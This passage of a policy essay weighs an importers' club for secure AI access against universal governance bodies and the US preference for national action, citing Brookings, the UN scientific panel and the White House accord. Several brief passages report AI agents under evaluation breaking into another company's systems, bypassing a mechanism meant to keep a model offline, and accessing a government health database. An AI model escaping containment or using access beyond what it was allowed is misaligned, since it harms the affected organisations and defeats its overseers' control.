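| Oil stocks, for comparison | Slowly | Oil largely replaces oil, apart from differences in grade | Member governments, or companies they regulate |
| Reserved compute | Over a few years, as chips wear out and better ones appear | Not without a model to run on it | The host country, though new chips mostly depend on American suppliers |
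| Stored open-weight models | Within months, compared with the frontier | Partly | Whoever holds a copy |
| Contracts with several suppliers | At renewal, or when a new model falls outside the terms | Yes, if another supplier has a comparable model and may export it | The suppliers and their governments |
| Mutual access guarantees | As fast as members' own models and chips fall behind | Only if a member has a frontier model | The members |

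Of these, reserved compute looks most like a stockpile. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests that Europe, Japan and South Korea jointly buy and maintain inventories of advanced AI chips. Chips in a warehouse would make a poor reserve, since they age while unused and need a data centre and electricity to run. Working data centres would be better, with companies and universities using them in normal times and essential services taking them over in an emergency. The IEA similarly lets members count spare production capacity towards their oil reserves. But a data centre in Norway can't run Fable 5 unless Anthropic supplies the model.

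Members could supply their own AI by storing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A stored copy doesn't decay and its developer can't switch it off, but it does fall behind newer models. In *Cut Off*, Leicht put developers such as China's DeepSeek six to nine months behind the frontier. By that estimate, a model stored on release would be 18 to 21 months behind after a year. Replacing it costs little as long as developers keep publishing new ones, but they could choose to stop. Tunguz, an investor, notes that the Chinese developer Z.ai released a smaller model freely in August 2026 and put conditions on its flagship two days later.

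The lag matters more for some tasks than for others. RUSI found that some open-weight models had come close to the frontier on cybersecurity tests, although closed models remained better at the hardest work of exploiting vulnerabilities. An older model can probably still summarise patient records, but it would be a worse choice for defending a bank against an attacker with a newer one.

The case for a club is also weaker for stored models than for oil. When Japan releases a barrel, that barrel is gone, but every country can download and keep its own copy of the same model, so members don't need a treaty to share it. A club could still help by testing the models, adapting them to public services and making sure that members with few chips have somewhere to run them.

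Contracts with several suppliers protect best against rising prices. Leicht recommends agreements between governments and major developers that set conditions for a whole economy, because ordinary subscriptions give customers few enforceable rights. Contracts offer little protection against a government order. Anthropic complied with the directive the same day, and even a customer with a perfect contract would have lost access. A second American supplier would have helped in June, since the directive named only two models. Having several American suppliers also protects customers if one company fails, but the US government could issue orders to all of them.

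Some of these contracts could be stronger. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposed that countries host data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access to frontier models, at least equal to that of the US commercial market. A developer that broke the deal could lose the electricity for an expensive data centre, so it would have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions. But a promise of equal access would not have helped during the first two weeks of the June suspension, because American customers had no access either. It would have started to matter on 26 June, when the first American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. An agreement would have to explicitly cover the stage when only some American customers have access.

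Mutual guarantees would commit members to sharing access to their own models and data centres. Uppsala University (2026) describes a partnership that would start with a few countries, pool their different resources and guarantee them access to the models it built. The usefulness of such a guarantee depends on the quality of the models it covers. Brookings cites a South Korean ministry's count of notable models in 2025, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Brookings judges the Korean models to be worse than the best American and Chinese ones.

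The members could try to build a frontier model together. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, including some 3 million advanced chips. He admits that his figures may be far off, and he doubts that governments will pay. The project would also need American chips and, at first, American coding agents, so the supplier it was meant to replace could obstruct it. In *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's essay but warns that people could use it to argue for doing nothing.

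### Objections to the comparison with oil

Leicht objects to national compute projects mainly because compute alone gives a country little. *Datacenter Delusions* separates four goals: running a few sensitive applications at home, running all domestic AI, training specialised models, and training frontier models. Each needs different chips and security. He found that most countries were buying too little compute for the ambitious goals and that their plans were too vague for the modest ones. They would also gain little power over the market. He expected the EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's own projects to reach perhaps 2% of world compute in early 2027, whereas a major oil producer in the 2010s controlled about 5% of world output. Brookings now expects the first gigafactories only around mid-2028.

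An emergency club could accept all of this and aim only for the first goal. Suppose hospitals, power grids and emergency services account for 5% of a member's AI use, and its own data centres can handle 10% of that use. A cutoff of all foreign AI would still hurt most businesses badly, but the essential services would keep running. The IEA's stocks have a similarly limited purpose. The club would have to decide in advance which services count as essential and regularly practise switching them to the fallback models. A hospital that had never practised would probably find during a cutoff that its software didn't work with the replacement.

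Chips also age, unlike oil. If a chip is useful for five years, members have to replace a fifth of their reserve every year to maintain it, buying the replacements from the suppliers they are worried about. Brookings points out that Japan's Noetra project, which builds models for robotics, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so remains exposed to US jurisdiction. Normal use of the data centres would recover some of the cost. Members could also run their fallback models for as long as the electricity and chips lasted, whereas a 90-day oil stock eventually runs out.

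A harder problem is that there are few suppliers, and the most important one, the United States, is an ally of most likely members. Brookings thinks Washington might respond to a club by adding conditions to chip licences, tightening cloud contracts or using its security relationships to discourage countries from joining. The United States already leads Pax Silica, a group that coordinates AI supply chains and has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would bar signatories from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft was aimed mainly at a Chinese organisation, and it is not publicly known whether it was sent, but its wording could also cover a club of importers.

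The United States could also offer members separate deals. Leicht asks whether Britain, for example, would refuse large data centre investments and an exemption from export controls. If Britain accepted, the other members would lose a contributor and bargaining power.

The usual reply is that the United States depends on these countries too. Europe, Japan and South Korea make lithography machines, memory chips and materials that the American AI industry needs. Leicht would have them threaten to withhold these supplies if Washington stopped selling chips to a joint project. Brookings argues that members should make this mutual dependence visible but not use it as a threat, because a threat would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Brookings is probably right about emergencies, because a ban on exporting lithography machines would mainly affect chips made months or years later, while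 losing access to a model takes effect the same day.

The last objection is that the United States, which joined the IEA as an oil importer willing to share its own supply, is the main exporter of AI. A club without it would lack the member with by far the most to share, but if it joined, the other members would be insuring against the decisions of a government inside the club. It's also hard to imagine the United States letting other countries vote on its national security orders. Exporters can belong to such a body, as Canada does in the IEA, where it helps the others because it can produce more oil in a crisis. The United States could help an AI club in a comparable way if a foreign supplier failed or an attack disabled data centres, but it could not credibly offer that help when its own decision had caused the shortage.

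### Sharing, bargaining or analysis

Members of an AI club could share a modest fallback, made up of tested open-weight models and reserved compute for essential services. They could not share access to a restricted model in the way the IEA's formal sharing system moves oil from better-supplied members to the others. An order excluding all foreigners from a model would cut off every member at once, so none would have access to share. If Washington exempted one member, that member still couldn't pass its access on without breaching the terms. A country can resell oil it has bought, but access to a model is a service that the supplier continues to provide and can restrict. The fallback would be worth having, and a few countries could begin without a treaty.

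Bargaining is more promising, provided that members offer something suppliers lack. Brookings emphasises purchasing power, since EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works and could commit part of it jointly. Leicht puts less weight on purchasing power because computing capacity is scarce, and a developer that already has more demand than it can meet gains little from another customer. He would offer electricity and sites for data centres instead. That seems the better offer while capacity is short, but purchasing power would matter more if the shortage eased.

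The club could also make fairly modest requests, such as advance notice of restrictions and priority for allied hospitals, banks and cyber defenders when access is restored. Washington could grant both without giving up its control, and both would help even when nobody had intended to harm the allies. To negotiate well, members would need to know which of their services depend on which models, how much compute they have and how long a switch would take. A small joint staff could collect this information, as the IEA's secretariat does for oil, but analysis alone would not reduce members' dependence.

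The main threat to a bargaining group is that its members settle separately. Leicht suggests that countries commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form they cannot simply take back if they leave. Brookings would make access to shared facilities depend on continued contributions. Both arrangements require governments to give up some freedom to make their own deals with Washington. Japan, South Korea and Britain could contribute a great deal, but they also rely on Washington for their security.

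## The case for a body open to every country

A club of importers would leave out most of the world, probably including China and perhaps the United States. Supporters of a universal body object that a danger from AI could easily begin or spread outside the club. Since 2025, a group of national leaders, the UN Secretary-General, OpenAI and the Chinese government have all called for wider arrangements, though they disagree about who should lead and what members would have to do.

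### Why outsiders matter more than they do for oil

The IEA can work with 32 members because the oil they release reaches the market whatever other countries do. Precautions against AI depend more on countries outside the group. If ten countries test every model carefully and an eleventh hosts a company that skips the tests and sells its model worldwide, the ten are still exposed. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, warns in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that developers might even move to the country with the weakest rules. Some governments accept the general point. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), available from the Government of the Netherlands, they call the risks of frontier models "inherently global" and say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone.

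This is an argument for including the countries where frontier developers work, which are far fewer than the UN's 193 members. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models. It puts the American share of computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. A body with only these two members could therefore reach nine tenths of that computing power, leaving at most a tenth for a body of all the other countries. Other countries become more important later, when cheaper computing allows more developers to reproduce a capability.

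The main reason to include countries that will never build a frontier model is trust. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess these models, so they must rely on others' tests. When an American institute evaluates a Chinese model, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a government in Africa or Latin America could reasonably suspect that commercial rivalry influenced the result, and it could doubt a Chinese evaluation of an American model for the same reason. A joint finding by American, Chinese and Nigerian scientists would probably be more convincing. Persuading these governments matters because only a country's own government can, for example, order its hospitals to stop using a model.

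Another argument is fairness. UN Secretary-General António Guterres says countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

### The proposals

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched a joint appeal on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The Dutch government published the call the next day, and Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries by then. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Singapore, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain,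 France, Japan and India had not signed.

The call proposes that companies accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. UN member states would build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

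The call's wording commits nobody to much. Stanciuc describes the institution's second task as verifying compliance, but the call's phrase is "enable verification", which is weaker. A body that verifies compliance has to test models or inspect data centres itself, whereas one that enables verification could publish testing methods and leave the testing and inspections to national AI institutes. The call also doesn't name any thresholds or specify who would decide that a model had crossed one.

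One of the signatories, the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, has separately proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board has limited membership and no founding treaty, so a body closely modelled on it would be neither open to every country nor very formal.

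At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Such a framework could be a treaty, a set of voluntary standards or a new organisation. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to agree on one.

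OpenAI's version would give the United States the leading role. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said that OpenAI would support a US-led global governance body with China as a member. He spoke hours before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave more detail in the Financial Times on 1 July, proposing a "US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make AI available to countries and companies that follow its rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The forum would also oversee AI developers and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely. Two weeks later, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) presented safety laws in California, New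 York and Illinois as groundwork for an American-led global framework.

Altman's forum would in principle be open to any country that met its conditions, which makes it partly a club. Countries worried about losing access to American models would have a strong reason to join, but they would also be accepting American leadership of the body that decided who kept access. OpenAI has its own interest in the proposal, since the forum would regulate OpenAI's competitors as well as OpenAI.

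China has gone furthest in legal terms. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten of the signatories are African and twelve Asian, and that the others include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Guterres attended the ceremony. Governments usually have to ratify a founding treaty before it takes effect, and it is unclear whether this agreement has taken effect. China describes the organisation's purpose only broadly, as promoting international cooperation and global governance.

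| Proposal | Who would take part | What it would do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Støre and Stubb's call | UN member states | Set standards, enable verification, convene states at capability thresholds | 21 countries and the European Commission had backed the idea by 22 September |
| Guterres's framework | UN member states | Agree on safety measures, testing and independent oversight | He has asked for it by November 2027 |
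| OpenAI's forum | Countries and companies that follow its rules, under US leadership | Set standards, analyse risks, give access to AI, oversee developers | A company's proposal |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories | Promote cooperation and global governance | Signed in July 2026, unclear whether in force |

### What the United Nations already has

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. The Secretary-General recommends 40 experts after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. The Assembly approved the first group in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Russia, India, Iran and Israel have one each. All serve in a personal capacity, so they don't speak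 for their governments.

The panel summarises existing research and does not recommend policies. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 on subjects including AI capabilities, jobs, security and human rights. Much of the report concerns what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, in which governments need evidence to make decisions but might be too late to act by the time they have it. The report represents a broad consensus, and members do not have to endorse every point.

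This is closer to pooling evidence than to pooling forecasts. The report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months, and adds that if this continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. It gives no probability for that scenario. In September the panel published a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that it does not predict a severe loss of control, but does not treat the uncertainty as reassurance either. This is a defensible position for scientists, but nobody will be able to score it for accuracy later.

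The panel has no role in coordinating a response. It is also not fully permanent, because it rests on a resolution rather than a treaty and depends at least partly on donors. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments limited the UN's part to administrative support because they worried that UN agencies competing for money and mandates would try to steer the panel.

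The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss the panel's findings, but it neither shares forecasts nor coordinates emergency responses. At the first meeting, the EU said the discussions needed a credible, independent scientific baseline, according to the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres describes the Dialogue and the panel as complementary, with the Dialogue giving every country a voice and the panel giving them all the same evidence. A government that discovered a dangerous AI system could not call on either to organise a response.

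### The nuclear model

Altman and Huang both point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency's method begins with counting. A state declares how much nuclear material each facility holds. Inspectors compare the facility's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved material between visits. The basic calculation is:

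Unaccounted material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should then have 210 kg. If inspectors find 209 kg, the missing kilogram may only reflect measurement error. If they find 200 kg, the 10 kg gap is larger than the 8 kg the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb, and the state has to explain it.

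Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to plutonium. They are physical objects with few manufacturers, so inspectors could count them. But a stolen model would not leave a gap in the accounts, as stolen plutonium does, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place. Counting chips also doesn't show whether a data centre is using them to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. An inspector would need technical access to tell.

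A limit on computing power would also become outdated much faster than the 8 kg limit on plutonium, which has stayed the same for decades. If costs fell at the rate Ho and colleagues cited, a compute limit would have to be ten times lower after two years to catch the same capability, and inspectors would have many more data centres to visit.

The politics of inspection are at least as awkward. SiliconANGLE points out that the nuclear agency did its work while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals, which shows that rivals can belong to the same body. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections on their own terms. Inspections of frontier AI would need to be strictest for the leading powers, because the United States and China have most of what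 inspectors would want to see.

In return, the treaty also offered states without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology, such as cancer treatment. This bargain probably transfers to AI better than the inspections do. Altman's forum would offer access to AI, Huang proposes a technology fund and a shared pool of computing power, and participants at the Barbados summit asked for regional pools of AI chips. Such offers could attract countries that lack AI, but they would do little to attract the United States or China, which already have it.

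Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz acknowledges that critics often reject nuclear-inspired proposals because the technologies differ, but argues that the comparison can still help researchers analyse rivalry between states and avoid approaches that failed, and can make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. These uses don't require AI to be countable, though copying nuclear inspections would.

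### The climate model

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments help define its questions, scientists carry out the assessment, and governments review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. A full cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, and the procedure has become harder as climate politics has become more divided. But a government that has approved the summary can't easily disown it.

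Climate scientists could work at this pace because the basic physics was well established and old measurements, such as temperature records from 1990, remain useful. An AI study may describe a model that its developer has since withdrawn. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four to seven months, it would increase three- to eightfold in a year and more than a thousandfold over a six-year cycle. Most of a climate-style assessment would then describe systems no longer in use.

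The UN panel avoids the worst of this problem by publishing annual reports, with short briefs between them. Its September brief came out as an advance unedited version within months of the incident it examined. Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel also doesn't need governments to approve its findings. Developing countries had wanted governments to have some limited say in guiding the panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Working without government approval saves time and protects the science, though governments may find it easier to ignore a report they never approved. The panel is too new to show which effect matters more.

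### A Global AI Observatory

Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues proposed something closer to forecast pooling in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory* (2023). Their observatory would keep a standard database of AI incidents, a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, and shared figures on spending, location and uses. It would publish an annual report with a rolling programme of predictions and scenarios, mainly about technology likely to reach the market within two or three years.

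The short horizon is the most useful feature. If the observatory predicted in 2027 what AI systems would be able to do by 2029, readers could check the prediction while many of the same officials were still in office. After several rounds, governments would know which forecasters and methods had been accurate, much as weather services do. The observatory would have to make its predictions precise enough to score, which might be difficult in an annual report on so many subjects.

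The OECD already monitors AI incidents, and Stanford University publishes an annual AI Index. The observatory would mainly add the register and the regular predictions, and governments could include both in the UN panel's work without a new treaty. In an emergency, the observatory would only supply information.

### Slow agreement, weak findings and absent powers

Critics of universal bodies expect them to be slow, and the history of the UN panel partly supports this view. Member states promised a panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, then took eleven months to agree on the founding resolution, about as long as the IEA's founders needed to negotiate a treaty. The panel's first report appeared ten months after the resolution. According to Oweke, member states settled on a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed principles, and left the panel's rules of procedure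 undefined.

Huang proposes starting with a general convention and adding detailed protocols as governments become willing to accept them. Huang also describes a useful rule from civil aviation, which requires a country that departs from an international standard to notify the aviation agency. Most members can then adopt a standard without waiting for the slowest, and everyone can see who hasn't applied it. Neither method would be quick enough for an emergency, so members would have to let a small group or an official act for them, as WHO's members let its director-general declare an international health emergency.

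Agreements among many countries also tend to be weaker. After a summit in New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, called for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI, but their statement contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. Scientific findings could be weakened in the same way if governments had to approve each sentence.

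The UN panel is some evidence that a body open to every country doesn't have to dilute its findings. Experts from rival countries agreed to write that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. However, the panel is not allowed to recommend what governments should do. Keeping the science separate from the negotiations protects the findings but doesn't make governments act on them. Four of the panel's members also hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, which could weaken trust in its independence.

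The absence of the United States and China is a harder objection to answer. Zeff and colleagues report that the leaders behind the September call see the US government as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that is driving American growth. Støre said he heard the American president saying that only beating China mattered. China has not signed the call either and has put its effort into an organisation based in Shanghai.

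Supporters could start without the United States and China and let them join later. This would work reasonably well for incident reports and shared testing methods, which are useful even when some countries don't contribute. It would work badly for verification, because almost all the frontier developers would be outside the body. OpenAI's plan aims to include both countries under American leadership, but China would probably be as unwilling to join an American-led body as the United States would be to join one in Shanghai. If each built its own organisation, other countries could have two sets of findings and no neutral way to choose between them.

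Forums that neither the United States nor China controls may offer a better opening. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, which includes both countries. The New Delhi statement shows that both will sign the same text if it is not binding. Even a purely scientific body might not get support from both, since the United States voted against appointing the UN panel, although two Americans now serve on it.

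## The case against founding a new organisation now

The Trump administration rejects all global governance of AI, and the American vote against the UN's scientific panel was part of that policy. Other sceptics want more international cooperation but doubt that a new organisation is the way to get it. Some expect a network of linked bodies to adapt faster than a single one, and others think governments may accept binding commitments only after a crisis.

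### The American preference for national action

The fullest official statement comes from the White House science adviser. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told delegates in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that rules should be local because they should serve the needs of particular people. He thinks international forums spread fear, which could leave AI as underused as nuclear power was for decades. He also thinks policies built around speculative risks protect established companies from competition and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He does support some rules, and wants the United States to update its existing frameworks sector by sector and use by use so that companies know what to expect.

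Kratsios described international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". A body that would license models or inspect data centres does face that dilemma, but the objection is much weaker against one that issues forecasts and alerts. The WMO cannot order a government to do anything, yet governments used its forecasts to prepare for the 2026 El Niño.

Other officials have not ruled out this kind of work. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the White House was highly sceptical of supranational bodies that try to govern. However, Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that he saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not yet decided how far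 to go. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported cooperation among like-minded nations but criticised burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and Chinese companies' influence on surveillance standards. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Helberg urged governments at a Pax Silica summit in June 2026 to see AI as an opportunity and to seek "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs.

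At the UN on 22 September, President Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said the United States would watch the technology through its Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position.

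The next day Kratsios warned the UN Security Council that international dialogue must not drift toward global governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. It also lists a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among that week's developments. Washington's willingness to make even a limited deal with its main rival suggests that it objects more to international authority over AI than to coordination.

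### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, a week after his UN speech, Trump hosted technology executives and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a deliberately light, one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". It asks each company for four layers of control, which Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, sets out:

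- internal controls that track a model's abilities in sensitive areas such as biology, check that it meets safety requirements and can block it from launching cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to manage those controls
- an external auditor to verify that the controls work
- an independent board committee to oversee the team, read the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals, though Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December, and *White House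 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

National action of this kind can be quick, and it reaches the companies directly. The companies have about three months from signing to hire an auditor, whereas UN member states took eleven months just to agree on their panel's founding resolution. In June the US government made Anthropic switch off Fable 5, which no international secretariat could have done. A foreign inspector would probably need the US government's consent even to enter an American developer's premises.

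The accord's content is less impressive. Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that the OpenAI model behind the summer's breach of another company, Hugging Face, had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. An outside auditor might have found that weakness earlier, but a company that chooses its own auditor can also replace one that finds too many problems. A company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment but not a fine. The signatories disagree about how much the accord settles. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", and the text leaves room for future laws. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

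The main problem for other countries is that all four layers operate inside the companies, and none obliges a company to warn a foreign government. On 23 September, for example, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Better controls at OpenAI would help Australia, but Australian officials can't enforce them or read the auditor's report. The accord also leaves out Chinese developers, so even perfect compliance would cover only some frontier developers.

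### Many linked bodies instead of one

Many supporters of international cooperation doubt that one organisation could handle AI. In a Brookings commentary, *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that it is too early to consolidate AI governance and that a "network of networks" would work better. Developers are often surprised by what their models can do, and further training can change a model after its release, so it would be hard to fix a central body's remit in advance. Close allies can also agree on more than a broad group that includes both the United States and China. Parallel efforts serve as experiments, and if one fails, the others can continue.

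Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body. Engineers, companies and other interested groups agree on its technical rules through a loose set of organisations. One of these, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, has managed domain names since before the US government gave up its formal role in managing them. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that engineers had to add much of the internet's security and privacy protection afterwards, a drawback that matters a good deal for AI.

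They also cite Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows roughly with the square of the number of its members. Five bodies can form 10 pairs, while 20 can form 190. Having many possible contacts helps researchers exchange ideas, but it is less helpful in an emergency, because somebody has to maintain all those contacts and nobody is responsible for making sure that a warning has reached everyone. A central office could reach the same 20 bodies with 20 calls.

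*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024), a Carnegie paper, uses "regime complex" to mean a set of overlapping international arrangements with no single authority above them. The one for climate includes treaties, the IPCC, development banks, networks of cities and the IEA. Klein and Patrick expect something similar for AI because different bodies can work on science, access and military use at the same time, membership can vary with the issue, and governments can start with informal agreements, without years of treaty negotiations.

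Klein and Patrick acknowledge that, without anyone to coordinate them, the bodies may leave gaps or duplicate one another's work. A country that dislikes one forum can turn to another or found a rival, as China arguably did in Shanghai two years later. They cite cyberspace as a warning of how badly disagreement among major powers can fragment the rules.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) drew a similar conclusion from a workshop with experts on aviation, nuclear energy, climate science and finance. It recommends asking which functions AI governance needs rather than which institution to copy. It adds that governments are less willing to make formal treaty commitments today than they were at the end of the Second World War, when they founded the civil aviation body. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it would have to follow any strict rules a strong central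 body made.

These arguments don't rule out a new organisation with a narrow job. Klein and Patrick accept that some functions may need entirely new institutions, and their climate example includes the IEA. The network argument, which is strongest against a single body for everything, is much weaker against a small office for emergency coordination if nobody in the network already does that work.

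### The institute network and the Paris Call

The network of national AI institutes is the closest existing candidate for this role. It began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper, reports that the institutes already collaborate on benchmarks, evaluations and joint tests. Some also have agreements with frontier developers that give them access other public bodies lack.

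The institutes still mainly do research and give advice. They depend largely on voluntary access or developers' self-reports, and governments often lack the legal authority to demand more. The network can help its members agree on how to test a model, but it cannot require developers to submit models or members to act together on a worrying result.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It comes closer to an emergency channel because its signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories also promise outside testing "where appropriate", but the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

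The mix of companies and governments is useful because a developer can in principle warn a foreign government directly, without waiting for the US government to pass the message on. But companies with an incident to report also have a reason to delay, and without a deadline nobody can say that an alert came too late.

### Two light bodies in practice

Two bodies that the G20 founded after earlier crises, the Financial Stability Board and the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS), better show what a light arrangement can achieve. AMIS pools forecasts for wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, so it is one of the closest precedents for a body that would share AI forecasts and respond to emergencies.

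| | Financial Stability Board | AMIS |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2009, after the global financial crisis | 2011, after two sharp rises in food prices |
| Staff | A few dozen people in Basel, many on loan from member authorities | A small secretariat at the UN's food agency in Rome, with staff from several international organisations |
| Participants | Finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about two dozen economies | G20 members and several other large producers, exporters and importers |
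| What it can require | Nothing by law, though members agree to reviews by their peers | Nothing by law, though participants agree to supply crop data |
| Emergency role | Members exchange information and coordinate, and national authorities act | Senior officials meet in a Rapid Response Forum to discuss policy |

The board has affected banks by publishing an annual list of those whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that banks scoring above a threshold go on the list, which automatically brings closer supervision, planning requirements and a duty to hold more capital. The board relies on national regulators to impose these measures, since it can't do so itself. They use powers they already have over every bank they license, so the board needs only a small central staff. Few governments have comparable powers over AI developers, so an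 AI body modelled on the board would have much less to coordinate.

Even with those powers, governments improvised in a crisis. Credit Suisse was on the board's list, and regulators in several countries had spent years preparing a plan for its orderly failure. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities instead took a few days to arrange a takeover by UBS. The preparation gave the Swiss another option, and regulators abroad knew whom to call, but the Swiss made the decision. Poorer countries had an even smaller part. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that these countries had little say in the rules that followed the financial crisis.

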